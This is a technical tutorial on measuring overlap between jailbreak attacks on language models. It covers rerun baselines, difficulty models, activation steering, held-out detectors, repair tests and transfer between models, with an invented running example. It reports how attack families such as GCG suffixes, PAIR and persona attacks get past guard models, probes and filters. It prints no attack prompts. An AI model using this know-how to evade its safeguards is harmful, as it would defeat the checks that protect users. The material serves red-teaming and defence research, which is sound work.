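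Whether a phi of 0.88 is high depends on how consistent the attacks are. Suppose the testers repeat A from its first step, and the second run breaks 41 behaviours, 38 of which the first run also broke. The phi between the two runs, which is A's rerun agreement, is 0.86. B resembles the first run of A as closely as the second run does, and it adds only 2 new behaviours while the second run adds 3. A tester therefore can't tell B apart from another run of A from these outcomes. C is plainly different, with a phi of −0.08.

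A little algebra shows what rerun agreement measures. Let $q_j$ be the chance that an attack breaks behaviour $j$ in one run, and let $p$ be the average of these chances. If the runs are independent, the chance that both break behaviour $j$ is $q_j^2$. Averaged over the behaviours, this is $p^2$ plus the variance of $q_j$, so rerun agreement is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q_j)}{p(1-p)}.$$

An attack's phi with itself is 1 if the attack always breaks some behaviours and never breaks the rest, and 0 if every behaviour has the same chance of being broken. Attack E, from the discussion of unequal attempts, looked like a new technique because it broke behaviours at random and so had a low phi with every other attack. Its phi with itself is also low, which shows that the low overlap comes from randomness.

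The expected gain from running the same attack once more is $p(1-p)(1-r)$. For A this is 3.4 percentage points, close to the 3 points in the example. A new attack should add clearly more than this before it is counted as different from a repeat run.

An inconsistent attack can't correlate strongly with anything, so testers need the rerun agreement of both attacks in a pair, $r_1$ and $r_2$. Dividing phi by $\sqrt{r_1r_2}$ corrects for the inconsistency and estimates how closely the two attacks' chances of success follow each other across behaviours. If C and D each had a rerun agreement of 0.6, their phi of 0.38 would become 0.63. Unequal ASRs can cap the corrected figure below 1, but when the ASRs are close it can exceed 1 by chance. If B's rerun agreement were also 0.86, the figure for A and B would be 1.02, which means only that the overlap is as high as the attacks' consistency allows.

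For attacks that use a fixed template, a few rewordings of the template make a better baseline than identical reruns. When an attack always sends the same text and the target's replies hardly vary, rerun agreement is close to 1, so changing a single word could make the template look like a distinct attack.

### Allowing for easy and hard behaviours

Suppose the testers add 100 behaviours to the running example that none of the four attacks can break. Phi between A and C rises from −0.08 to 0.12 because both attacks fail on all the new behaviours, although neither attack has changed. Any mixture of easy and hard behaviours raises phi in this way, so a positive phi doesn't by itself show that two attacks have anything in common.

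Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s. They hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently, so that a system could rely on one when another failed. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the evidence. In one well-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions on a million test cases and found far more simultaneous failures than they would have expected if the versions had failed independently.

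An earlier model by Eckhardt and Lee explains why this can happen even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that one version fails on is more likely to be hard, and another version is more likely to fail on it too. In the review's worked example, a randomly chosen version fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs, but the model gives 0.37%, about 110 times as much.

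Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions written by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. For two attacks, the joint success rate is $p_1p_2$ plus the covariance, across behaviours, between their chances of success. The covariance can be negative if one attack tends to work where the other doesn't, and the pair then covers more behaviours than independent attacks with the same success rates would.

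To separate shared difficulty from other overlap, testers can fit a model with a term for each behaviour. For attack $i$, behaviour $j$ and run $s$,

$$\log\frac{\Pr(x_{ijs}=1)}{\Pr(x_{ijs}=0)} = \alpha_i + u_j, \qquad u_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the strength of the attack and $u_j$ is the ease of the behaviour, which the model assumes is the same for all attacks. The analysis has three steps:

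1. Fit the model to every attack, behaviour and run.
2. For each pair of attacks, calculate the phi that the fitted model predicts, given that ease is all they share.
3. Subtract this from the observed phi. A positive remainder means that the attacks overlap more than shared difficulty explains, and a negative one means that they overlap less.

A simpler check is to group the behaviours by difficulty and measure phi within the groups. In the running example, difficulty can be judged by how many of the other two attacks, C and D, break a behaviour. Both fail on 68 behaviours, exactly one succeeds on 21, and both succeed on 11. Pooling the correlations within these three groups gives A and B a phi of 0.87, down from 0.88 before grouping. This measure of difficulty is crude, but the result gives no sign that difficulty accounts for the overlap.

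The importance of difficulty, measured by the standard deviation of the behaviour terms, $\sigma$, varies widely between test sets. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fitted a similar model to prompts from human participants and found $\sigma$ = 1.92. A prompt one standard deviation easier than average therefore had about seven times the odds of success, although some of that may reflect the prompt's wording rather than the underlying request. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) varied the image that accompanied each request and found $\sigma$ = 0.76 and 0.64 in two experiments, so a request one standard deviation easier than average had only about twice the odds.

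The result also depends on which attacks are in the suite. If most of them use role play, the estimates of general difficulty will mostly reflect which behaviours are easy to elicit with role play. Adjusting for difficulty will then remove part of the overlap between A and B that the tester wanted to find. Giving each family equal weight reduces the problem, as does estimating difficulty only from attacks outside the two families that the tester is comparing.

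Adjusting for behaviour difficulty helps investigate why two attacks overlap, which outcomes alone can't establish. It's the wrong adjustment for estimating how many behaviours a pair will break. Even if A and B succeed together only because the same 38 behaviours are easy, B still adds just 2 points.

### Intervals from resampling the behaviours

A phi based on 100 behaviours is an estimate, because another 100 would have given a different value. To estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, the tester draws 100 behaviours at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, recalculates phi, and does this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the values form a 95% confidence interval. Each draw must keep all of a behaviour's results together, across attacks and runs, because separating them would destroy the overlap the tester is trying to measure.

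The binomial distribution directly gives an interval of 0 to 5 points for B's marginal gain after A, and about 8 to 22 points for C's gain after A. For phi, a standard large-sample formula gives intervals of about 0.78 to 0.97 for A and B, −0.27 to 0.11 for A and C, and 0.16 to 0.60 for C and D. The bootstrap would produce similar intervals. With 100 behaviours, a tester can be confident that A and B overlap much more than A and C, but small differences between pairs could easily be due to chance.

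Chung and colleagues use a different bootstrap, which resamples each column separately to break the link between them and estimate the phi or Jaccard overlap expected from unrelated columns. This tests whether two attacks are independent. Shared difficulty makes some overlap almost inevitable, so comparing phi with rerun agreement is usually more informative. The tester can calculate the difference between the two in every resample and check whether the resulting interval includes zero.

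Resampling behaviours doesn't capture the randomness of the attacks themselves. For that, testers need repeated runs, and two may be too few.

### Seven safeguards and two runs of the same attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed applied both controls to defences. Developers often put several safeguards around a model in the hope that one will stop what another misses, which works best if the safeguards fail on different inputs. The study tested seven:

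- a filter that blocks text the target model finds improbable
- a statistical check for odd strings of characters
- a guard model, which classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe
- two probes that look for signs of harm in the target's internal activity, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer
- a standing instruction that encourages refusal
- an aggregator that sends altered copies of the prompt to the target and takes a majority vote

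The main target was Vicuna-7B, and the second was Llama-2-7B, which refuses more readily. The 100 behaviours came from the public test set JailbreakBench. The genetic search attacked each safeguard separately, in three independent runs, with the identity of the safeguard available to it.

The paper separates three quantities that people often confuse. Behaviour-level co-vulnerability is the extent to which attacks succeed on the same behaviours when the attacker adapts the prompt to each safeguard. Prompt-level co-failure is the extent to which two safeguards let the same prompt through. The assembled-stack residual is how often an attacker succeeds against all the safeguards working together. None of these can substitute for another. For example, two safeguards might fail on the same behaviours but to different prompts, so each would block the prompts that get past the other.

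For the behaviour-level comparison, Alotaibi and Ahmed first attacked Vicuna three times with no safeguards. Agreement between pairs of runs was 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, averaging 0.620. They then calculated phi for all 21 pairs of safeguards. For the 15 pairs without the guard model, phi ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five of these exceeded the rerun average by at most 0.026, but the typical bootstrap interval was 0.343 wide. No pair was distinguishable from two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. By the usual square-root rule, detecting an excess of 0.026 would take more than 4,000 behaviours.

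The guard model's pairs had much lower phi values, from 0.014 to 0.110. Only 3% of attacks on it succeeded, so there were few successes in which to measure overlap.

Differences in how hard the behaviours were to break explained most of the overlap among the other safeguards. Their average phi fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171, after adjusting for how often the attack broke each behaviour on the undefended model. The statistical model with a term for each behaviour predicted a phi of 0.487 from difficulty alone, 83% of the observed value. The standard deviation of those terms was 2.73, so a behaviour one standard deviation easier than average had about 15 times the odds of being broken.

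The genetic search succeeded 74% of the time against the undefended model, and between 72% and 75% of the time with five of the six safeguards other than the guard model. Attacking the model behind two of these five safeguards in turn is very similar to attacking the undefended model twice, so the agreement with the rerun baseline is not very surprising. The agreement is a good check that the method works, but it provides little evidence about how much two effective safeguards would overlap.

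The prompt-level results confirm that most of the safeguards had little or no effect. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested all 800 final prompts from the eight searches against every safeguard. The improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so their results were identical to each other and to having no safeguard. Two other safeguards blocked 7 and 30 prompts.

The same test produces a transfer matrix, with a row for each search that found prompts and a column for each safeguard the prompts were tested against. The safeguard explained 97.7% of the variance in success rates, and the search explained 0.7%. Much of that difference comes from the guard model, against which success rates were near zero. With the guard model excluded, the safeguard explained 66.7% of the variance and the search explained 8.5%, while prompts succeeded 71.7% of the time against the safeguard they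 were written for and 69.5% of the time against the others. This test used only one run.

Finally, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked stacks of safeguards. The stack of all six safeguards other than the guard model let through 57% of attacks. When tested separately, the six had all failed on the same 47% of behaviours, so the separate results made the stack look stronger than it was.

The method was much less informative on Llama 2, where the attack broke only about 15 of 100 behaviours. After two runs, the baseline agreement between reruns was 0.504 and no pair of safeguards exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna. The third run added agreements of 0.237 and 0.171, which lowered the average to 0.304. Eight pairs then exceeded it, but none by more than the scatter in the baseline. Accounting for difficulty removed only 34% of the overlap on Llama 2, compared with 48% for the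 rewriting attack on Vicuna.

Yang's study of AI agents shows that correlation can distinguish between kinds of safeguards when the safeguards catch more. Yang tested four language-model judges and 174 text-matching rules on 560 actions that a safeguard should block. When referring an action to a human counted as a miss, the median phi was 0.43 between two judges and 0.01 between a judge and the rules. Part of this difference may arise because the rules' developers had tuned them on some of the same actions. On an outside set of actions, the rules missed over half, and their overlap with the judges was only about midway between independence and complete overlap. Yang also found that difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on how it was measured and what counted as a miss. A single percentage for difficulty, such as the 71% on Vicuna, should therefore be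 reported with the method used to calculate it.

### Which steps carry over to attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed mostly compared safeguards under a fixed attack, whereas a red-teaming suite compares attacks on a fixed target. Phi, its ceiling and the bootstrap apply unchanged, because they need only a table of successes and failures by behaviour. The joint-rate identity is easier to apply to attacks, because two attacks can add to union coverage with entirely different prompts. For two stacked safeguards, it gives the failure rate only if both face the same prompt.

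Both controls need small changes. The safeguards study could use one rerun baseline because the attack stayed the same, but a suite needs a separate one for each attack on the target model. The difficulty model needs a term for each attack instead of each safeguard. The study's simpler adjustment used the success rate on the undefended model, and the closest equivalent in a suite is the success rate of the unmodified request. On Vicuna that was only 7%, too low to separate moderately hard behaviours from very hard ones, so results from other attack families may be a better guide to difficulty.

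Prompt-level co-failure has no equivalent for two attacks on one target, because the attacks use different prompts. The transfer matrix doesn't apply either. It covers prompts moved between safeguards around the same model, so the 97.7% figure isn't evidence that attacks transfer between models. The failure to separate the safeguards also doesn't mean that attack families are interchangeable. The nearest equivalent to an assembled stack is a single prompt that combines two techniques. Testers have to run that combination, because separate results may not predict how it will perform.

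On undefended Vicuna, rerun agreement was 0.620 for the study's genetic search and 0.296 for its rewriting attack, while phi between the two attacks was 0.21. Phi couldn't have exceeded 0.32 with such unequal success rates, so the lower value doesn't show that the families differ. Marginal gain is easier to interpret. On this target, the rewriting attack added 2 percentage points, compared with about 7 expected from running the genetic search again, perhaps because the rewriting attack tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts.

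The rewriting attack's low consistency also bears on the PAIR templates that Maple and colleagues tested on Mistral-7B, whose union coverage was 19 points above the best template's ASR of 69%. They interpret such gaps as a sign that variants complement one another. PAIR works much like the rewriting attack. If the best template had the rewriting attack's rerun agreement of 0.296, running it again would be expected to add about 15 of those 19 points. The models and settings differ, and the rewriting attack's three rerun agreements ranged from 0.178 to 0.402, so the calculation can't establish whether the templates complement one another, but it shows why union coverage needs to be compared with a rerun.

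Overlap also depends on the target's safeguards. With the guard model in place, the genetic search succeeded 9 times in 300, and the rewriting attack added 55 successes. A tester who had dropped the rewriting attack because it was redundant on the unguarded model would have missed most of the successful attacks on the guarded one.

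## Testing whether attacks exploit the same weakness

An outcome table shows which behaviours two attacks break but not why they break them. In the running example, A and B break 38 of the same behaviours, and several explanations fit. The model might fail to apply its refusal training inside any story, so one repair would stop both attacks. Or A might work because of its story and B because of an instruction about tone that comes with its character, so repairing how the model handles stories would stop only A.

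Low overlap doesn't show that two attacks exploit different weaknesses, either. A and C have a phi of −0.08, yet both might work because the model's refusal training mostly covered plain, direct requests. Encoding can garble a long technical request, and role play may suit only requests that fit a plot. If the two attacks fail for different reasons, they will succeed on different behaviours even though they exploit the same weakness.

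"The same weakness" needs a definition, because in a broad sense all jailbreaks exploit the same one, which is that the model can write harmful text and doesn't refuse. For a red team, it works best to say that two attacks share a weakness if a repair that is designed for one, and leaves harmless requests alone, also stops the other. The direct test is to make the repair and rerun the attacks. Comparing the model's internal activity, or training a detector without one attack family, usually takes less work but gives only indirect evidence.

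### Comparing changes inside the model

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Researchers treat such a list as a point in space and a change in it as an arrow, so they can check whether two attacks push the model in the same direction. On an open-weight model, the test goes as follows:

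1. Run each harmful request with and without the attack, and record the activations at a middle layer, at the last token of the instruction.
2. Subtract the activations for the plain request from those for the attack, and average the differences over all requests. The result is the attack's direction.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between two attacks' directions. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
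4. Take prompts on which the other attack succeeds, subtract the first attack's direction from the activations while the model responds, and count the remaining successes. Researchers call this steering.
5. Repeat step 4 with a random direction of the same length. Also apply the attack's direction to harmless requests, to check that the model still answers them.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) compared jailbreaks in this way on four older models: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. The study started with 25 jailbreak types and 352 harmful requests, and built directions for the types that worked well on each model. All the directions had positive cosine similarities with one another, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

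Those similarities are less impressive than they look, because every direction has the same plain requests subtracted from it. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the average activations under two attacks and $b$ the average for the plain requests, all measured from a common centre. If the three are at right angles and equally long, then

$$\cos(a_1-b,\;a_2-b)=\frac{|b|^2}{\sqrt{2}\,|b|\cdot\sqrt{2}\,|b|}=\frac{1}{2}.$$

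Two attacks with nothing in common would score 0.5 under these assumptions. A tester can get a better baseline by wrapping the same requests in harmless text, such as long formatting instructions.

The steering results are stronger. For each type, Ball and colleagues took 20 successful prompts they had not used to build the direction, so the success rate before steering was 100%. The table gives the average success rate after steering across all types, including the type used to build the direction.

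| Model | After subtracting a jailbreak direction | After subtracting a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0–13.1%, depending on the direction | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0–13.9% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0–0.4% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 0–10.7% | 71.4% |

One of the directions came from GCG, an attack that appends a machine-optimised string of apparent gibberish. On the three models where the researchers tried it, subtracting this direction stopped every jailbreak in the test, including role play and other attacks written in ordinary language. Disruption alone can't explain this, because a random direction had a much weaker effect. But subtracting an attack's direction also adds back some of the activations of a plain harmful request, which these models usually refuse. Steering may therefore restore refusal without undoing whatever the attack did.

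Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid the shared baseline in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, a study of vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They drew their direction from the average harmful prompt that the model refused to the average one that it answered. They built one direction for each of five categories of harm and tested it on the other four. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, success fell from 77–92% to 4–25%. The categories are topics such as financial harm and self-harm, so this result shows that one kind of attack works similarly across topics, but not whether different attacks work alike.

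Another of their experiments is more relevant to attack families. Removing a single direction, built from harmful text paired with images, cut the success of five other attacks on the same model from 64–85% to 9–15%, while scores on three tests of ordinary ability barely changed. In a separate check on one dataset, removing the direction lowered success from 84.9% to 12.4%, while removing a random one lowered it only to 84.2%. Adding the direction to requests that the model had refused made 68–80% of them succeed. The direction clearly affects whether this model refuses, but the five attacks could still act on it through different mechanisms.

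*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured two directions separately in Llama-3.1-8B, one for how strongly the model represents a request as harmful and one for refusal, and found that attacks affected them differently. DAN, a persona attack, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. PAIR did the reverse, and CodeAttack, which hides the request in program code, suppressed both. Once the model began to answer, DAN and PAIR looked alike, while CodeAttack remained distinct. Whether DAN and PAIR appear to exploit the same weakness can therefore depend on when they are compared. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), an expert examining individual neurons found that some attack families shared a pathway, while rewritten instructions took another.

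### Training a detector without one family

If attacks succeed for the same reason, a detector trained on some families should recognise successes from a family it has never encountered. The usual procedure is to hold out one family at a time:

1. Decide what the detector should predict. To study a shared weakness, this must be whether an attack succeeds, not merely whether a prompt contains an attack.
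2. Remove every variant of one family from the data used for training and tuning. Remove related harmless data too, as *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) does by holding out harmless sessions from the same computers as the attacks.
3. Balance successes and failures within each remaining family.
4. Train the detector, test it on the missing family, and compare it with a detector that had examples of that family.
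5. Repeat for every family.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests on five open-weight models. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from the prompt's last token whether an attack would succeed. When all the attacks appeared in training, accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two. They then took the ten most successful attacks and held out each in turn. Mean accuracy on the held-out attacks was typically under 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, on which the probes transferred better.

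These results are evidence against a single feature that makes all jailbreaks work, but two problems weaken them. The first is that a probe can do well on known attacks by identifying the family. If one family succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, a probe that only tells them apart is right 90% of the time, but it has learned nothing that would help predict whether attacks from a third family succeed. Balancing successes and failures across the whole dataset, as Kirch and colleagues did, doesn't prevent this, so step 3 balances them within each family.

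The other problem is that there were few successes to learn from. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best attack succeeded on about 42 requests (14%), and the median attack on about 6. The Mistral model had the most successes, with a median rate of 26%, which may partly explain its better transfer.

Detectors of attack prompts do far better on unseen families. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, held out five types of jailbreak and caught 92–100% of each with a text classifier. Three of the five types belong to one larger group, so close relatives of the missing type stayed in training. The researchers also used classifiers to label most prompts by type, so some mislabelled examples of the missing type probably stayed in training too. The least similar type, an appeal to ethics, had the lowest detection rate.

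*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an average detection rate of 99.98% across four held-out attack families, with no false alarms. All four try to extract a model's hidden instructions, so the detector could be picking up that shared goal. In *BASIS* (2026), probes trained on one of six types of prompt injection also worked on the other five. None of these results conflicts with the poor transfer that Kirch and colleagues found, because a prompt can look unusual in ways unrelated to why it succeeds.

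The choice of threshold can also change the answer. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on twelve attack families. On Llama-2, one detector ranked a randomly chosen prompt from a suffix attack, which appends an optimised string, above a harmless one 94% of the time. It caught 11.4% of the attack prompts when the threshold flagged 5.4% of real users' harmless prompts, but it caught every attack prompt when the threshold flagged 7.6%. Testers should therefore report detection and false-alarm rates across all thresholds, because a single threshold could make this family look either new or familiar.

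### How both sets of results can hold

The steering experiments show that steering in one direction is enough to restore refusal. But a fix that works across attacks doesn't show that they exploit the same weakness. A detector would transfer between attacks only if they left the same trace in the activations before the model responds.

*HARC* applies this approach to defence. Chua and colleagues retrained models so that the harmfulness and refusal signals rise together, while the model reads the prompt and while it answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate across four attacks fell by a factor of 4.67, although the attacks they had examined disrupted the signals in different ways.

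The papers conflict in their stronger claims. Ball and colleagues tentatively suggest that different jailbreaks may work through a similar internal mechanism, while Kirch and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit distinct features. If a single direction at the end of the prompt determined whether every attack succeeded, a probe trained on those activations should have found it and kept working on a new attack family. The probe mostly failed on new families, though it could have missed a shared feature if it had learned to identify families.

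Ball and colleagues (2024) found that effective jailbreaks lowered the model's harmfulness signal on most of the models they tested, but in *HARC* the persona attack left it intact. Part of this disagreement may come from how the signal was measured, since Ball and colleagues took their main signal from a token where activations also reflect refusal.

The models differ too. Most of the attacks that Ball and colleagues selected succeeded on over half of the requests, while in the probe study the median success rate was between 2% and 26%, depending on the model. Models with little safety training may have one large weakness, which more training removes, leaving several smaller ones. The better transfer on the untuned Mistral model fits this idea. Checking this would require running both tests on the same models before and after safety training.

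### Fixing one weakness and rerunning the rest

The most direct test is also the most expensive, because it requires a repaired model and a full rerun of the suite:

1. Build a repair from examples of one family only, and confirm that it stops that family on new behaviours.
2. Build a placebo repair by the same method from the same harmful requests, without the attack.
3. Run every attack from its first step against the original model, the repaired one and the placebo, so that adaptive attacks can adjust.
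4. Run harmless requests that resemble the attack in wording or structure.
5. Compare each attack's fall in success with its fall under the placebo and with the difference between two ordinary runs.
6. Repeat with a repair built from another family. A repair for A may stop B even if a repair for B doesn't stop A.

The placebo is necessary because training on A's prompts also trains the model to refuse the requests they contain. That could weaken every attack in the suite, even if the attacks have nothing in common.

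Suppose the developer in the running example repairs the weakness behind A. A falls from 42 successes to 4, B from 40 to 5, C from 23 to 21 and D from 20 to 12, while the placebo lowers each by no more than 3. A and B very probably share a weakness. C's fall is no larger than under the placebo. D's result is harder to interpret because, if its rerun agreement is 0.6, the difference between two ordinary runs has a standard deviation of about 3.6 behaviours. A fall of 8 is suggestive, but another run is needed.

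The harmless requests help testers detect repairs that just make the model refuse too much. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) pair each jailbreak with 19 harmful variants, 5 harmless prompts with the same structure and 5 harmless prompts that reuse its harmful words. They tested four repairs that adjust activations and found that a repair could strongly suppress the harmful variants but also make the model refuse many of the harmless prompts. Scores on a general knowledge test could stay nearly unchanged, so a tester who checked only general ability would have missed these refusals.

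*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which one standard method of retraining made the model OpenChat-3.5 reject 99.95% of prompts across nine types of attack, but let through only 1.2% of harmless prompts. The attack results alone would make all nine types seem to share a weakness.

Their own repair, which strengthens or weakens some of the components that carry information between tokens, was far more selective. They trained it on 15 harmless and 15 harmful prompts, with the harmful ones split equally among plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts. On OpenChat-3.5, rejection of PAIR, which was absent from training, rose from 30% to 82%, and the model still accepted 98% of harmless prompts. Five of the six unseen attack types search for adversarial strings much as GCG does, so PAIR was the only one that differed greatly from GCG. The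 plain requests in the training data may also explain part of the improvement.

Whether a repair works against other attacks depends on the repair as well as on the attacks. Obidov and colleagues trained another method, ASGuard, on the same examples. On a DeepSeek model, average rejection was 61.7% with no repair, 62.1% with ASGuard and 92.1% with AttentionSwitch. When a repair doesn't work against other attacks, the cause may therefore be a limitation of the repair.

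*Snare* (2026) comes closer to the ideal test because its defence targets only suffix attacks. Average success also fell from 38% to 4% for manually written jailbreaks, from 41% to 8% for an attack that splits up the request, and from 17% to 6% for PAIR. *Snare* compares the defence with ordinary refusal training and concludes that exposure to the same harmful requests doesn't fully explain the defence's resistance to suffix attacks. The drops for the other families would need the same check before a team treated them as evidence of a shared weakness.

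Earlier work tested a narrower kind of transfer, from examples of an attack strategy to variants of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave defences one example of each of six attack strategies and had a language model generate many similar ones. Their best input filter cut attack success by 99.6% on new examples of the strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions. All six strategies were in the training data, so the experiment supports grouping variants within a family but not merging families.

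Repairs can also make other attacks easier. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of a detector's harmful reference prompts with prompts that resembled the suffix attack it kept missing. On Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while a placebo replacement with ordinary harmful prompts left it at 0.2%. Average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the suffix attack, and average detection of the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Testers who rerun only the attacks that seem related to the targeted one would miss such losses.

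### New attacks as recombinations of old skills

An attack can exploit more than one weakness. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) that new jailbreaks largely recombine skills from earlier ones. For example, an attack that places an encoded request inside a story would share one weakness with an encoding attack and another with a storytelling attack, even if those two had none in common. Merging attacks pair by pair could then put all three in one group by mistake.

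Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, looked for redundancy among 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers. In a two-dimensional plot of Mistral-7B's activations, prompts from different families often lay close together. They then fine-tuned the model on prompts spread widely across the activation space. With 100 such prompts, the model refused 498 of about 2,000 test attacks, compared with 461 after training on a random selection. On a test set of combined skills, it refused 940 attacks, compared with 905 after random selection. The advantage appeared at all six training sizes but never exceeded about two percentage points.

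The plot is weak evidence that the attacks share skills. Even 25 dimensions captured only 73% of the variation, so the plot's two dimensions must leave out much more. Ball and colleagues saw nearly the opposite pattern, with each type of jailbreak forming its own cluster. They first subtracted the plain request's activations, which removes much of the effect of the topic. Kang and colleagues plotted the activations without this subtraction, so some of the overlap in their plot may reflect similar requests.

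*Rapid Response* includes a small test of recombination. Two of its six altered strategies borrow a technique from another strategy in the training data, such as encoding the messages of a multi-turn attack. The filter's good average on altered strategies is encouraging, but that average also includes the four that involve no such borrowing. A stricter test would be to list the skills used in older attacks, train a repair on combinations of them, and measure how well the repair stops attacks published later. The publication date matters because a long enough list of skills can describe almost any prompt after the fact.

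### What each result allows a team to merge

| Result on one model | What the team can merge | What stays separate |
|---|---|---|
| Two attacks have more similar directions than harmless wrappers do | The attacks, into one group for further testing | Findings and tests |
| One attack's direction stops the other, a random one doesn't, and harmless requests still work | The explanation of how refusal fails | The ways in which the attacks cause that failure |
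| A detector trained without a family still catches it at the deployed threshold | That family's training examples with the others', for this detector | Attacks on the model itself |
| A repair for either attack stops the other, and a placebo doesn't | Two findings, into one weakness | Both attacks, as tests of later models |

Negative results don't show that two attacks exploit different weaknesses. Dissimilar directions may converge at a later layer, a detector may have learned the wrong feature, and a repair may be too narrow. A team that wants to report two separate weaknesses needs positive evidence, such as a repair that reliably stops A on new behaviours but leaves C's success rate unchanged.

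In the running example, the developer could report A and B as one weakness after a repair built from B also stopped A. C would be a separate finding, and D would stay unclassified until another run.

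## Measuring transfer from one model to another

The repair test in the running example suggests that A and B share a weakness on one model, but it can't show whether either attack works on another. To find out, testers can rerun each attack from its first step on the new model, which gives a new outcome table, or save the prompts it produced against the old model and replay them unchanged on the new one. Only a replay measures transfer. For a fixed template the two tests are the same, but an adaptive attack such as PAIR, when rerun, would write new prompts for the new model and would probably do better with them than with the saved ones.

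### Four rates from one set of results

Suppose the testers replay every prompt from A and C on a second model, including the prompts that failed on the first.

| | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent to both models | 100 | 100 |
| Successes on the first model | 42 | 23 |
| Successes on the second model | 30 | 20 |
| Successes on both models | 24 | 16 |
| **Success on the second model, among all prompts** | 30% | 20% |
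| **Success on both models, among all prompts** | 24% | 16% |
| **Success on the second model, among successes on the first** | 57% | 70% |
| **Second model's ASR divided by the first model's** | 0.71 | 0.87 |

Researchers use all four figures in bold to measure transfer. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, defines two measures, the success rate among all prompts and the ratio of the two ASRs. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of requests that succeed on both models by the total number of requests. The matrix from Dziemian and colleagues covers only prompts that succeeded on the source model. A transfers better than C if the denominator is all prompts, but worse if it is only the prompts that succeeded on the source model.

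The rate among all prompts estimates how many behaviours a saved set of prompts will break on a new model. The rate among source successes must be compared with the rate among source failures to estimate how well success on the old model predicts success on the new one. In the example, 6 of the 58 A prompts that failed on the first model (10%) and 4 of the 77 C prompts that failed (5%) succeed on the second, so success on the first model is a strong predictor for both attacks. A study that replays only successful prompts can't make this comparison.

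The ratio of ASRs is the least informative of the four measures. If an attack breaks 20 behaviours on one model and a different 20 on the other, the ratio is 1 even though no successes transferred.

Cai and colleagues' measure can't exceed the attack's ASR on the source model, so a low value may mean either poor transfer or a weak attack. They sent prompts written against three large models to six small ones, and found that sampling up to 35 responses per prompt barely changed the transfer rate. This is largely because their formula averages over the responses. If they had counted a prompt as transferred when any response succeeded, more responses could have raised the rate but not lowered it.

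### How often a success repeats on the same model

A transfer rate of 57% sounds like a loss of almost half, but some of A's successes would also have failed on a second try against the first model. If an attack has an average success rate of $p$ and a rerun agreement of $r$, the expected share of its successes that recur in another run is

$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[q_j^2]}{\mathrm{E}[q_j]} = p + r(1-p),$$

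where $q_j$ is again the chance of breaking behaviour $j$. For A, with $r = 0.86$, this is 92%, and in the example 38 of 42 successes (90%) did recur. If C's rerun agreement is 0.6, its expected share is 69%. C's successes therefore carry over to the second model about as reliably as they recur on the first, while A loses about a third of its repeatable successes.

The adjustment matters most for attacks that succeed by luck. Attack E, which has a 1% chance of succeeding on every behaviour, would repeat only 1% of its successes on the same model, so testers could learn nothing about the second model from a transfer rate near zero. For adaptive attacks, testers should replay the saved prompts on the source model too, because a new search would produce different prompts.

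### Reading a matrix of sources and targets

Larger studies collect prompts that succeeded on several source models and replay them on several targets. In the invented matrix below, each cell is the percentage of a source's successful prompts that also succeed on the target. Models R and Z come from the same developer.

| Source of the prompts | Target X | Target Y | Target Z | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
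| P | 74 | 54 | 22 | 50 |
| Q | 64 | 44 | 12 | 40 |
| R | 42 | 22 | 26 | 30 |
| **Mean** | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 |

The highest rate is from P to X, which might suggest that these two models are alike. But prompts from P do well everywhere, and X is weak against prompts from every source. A simple model separates the effects:

$$T_{st} = m + a_s + v_t + e_{st}.$$

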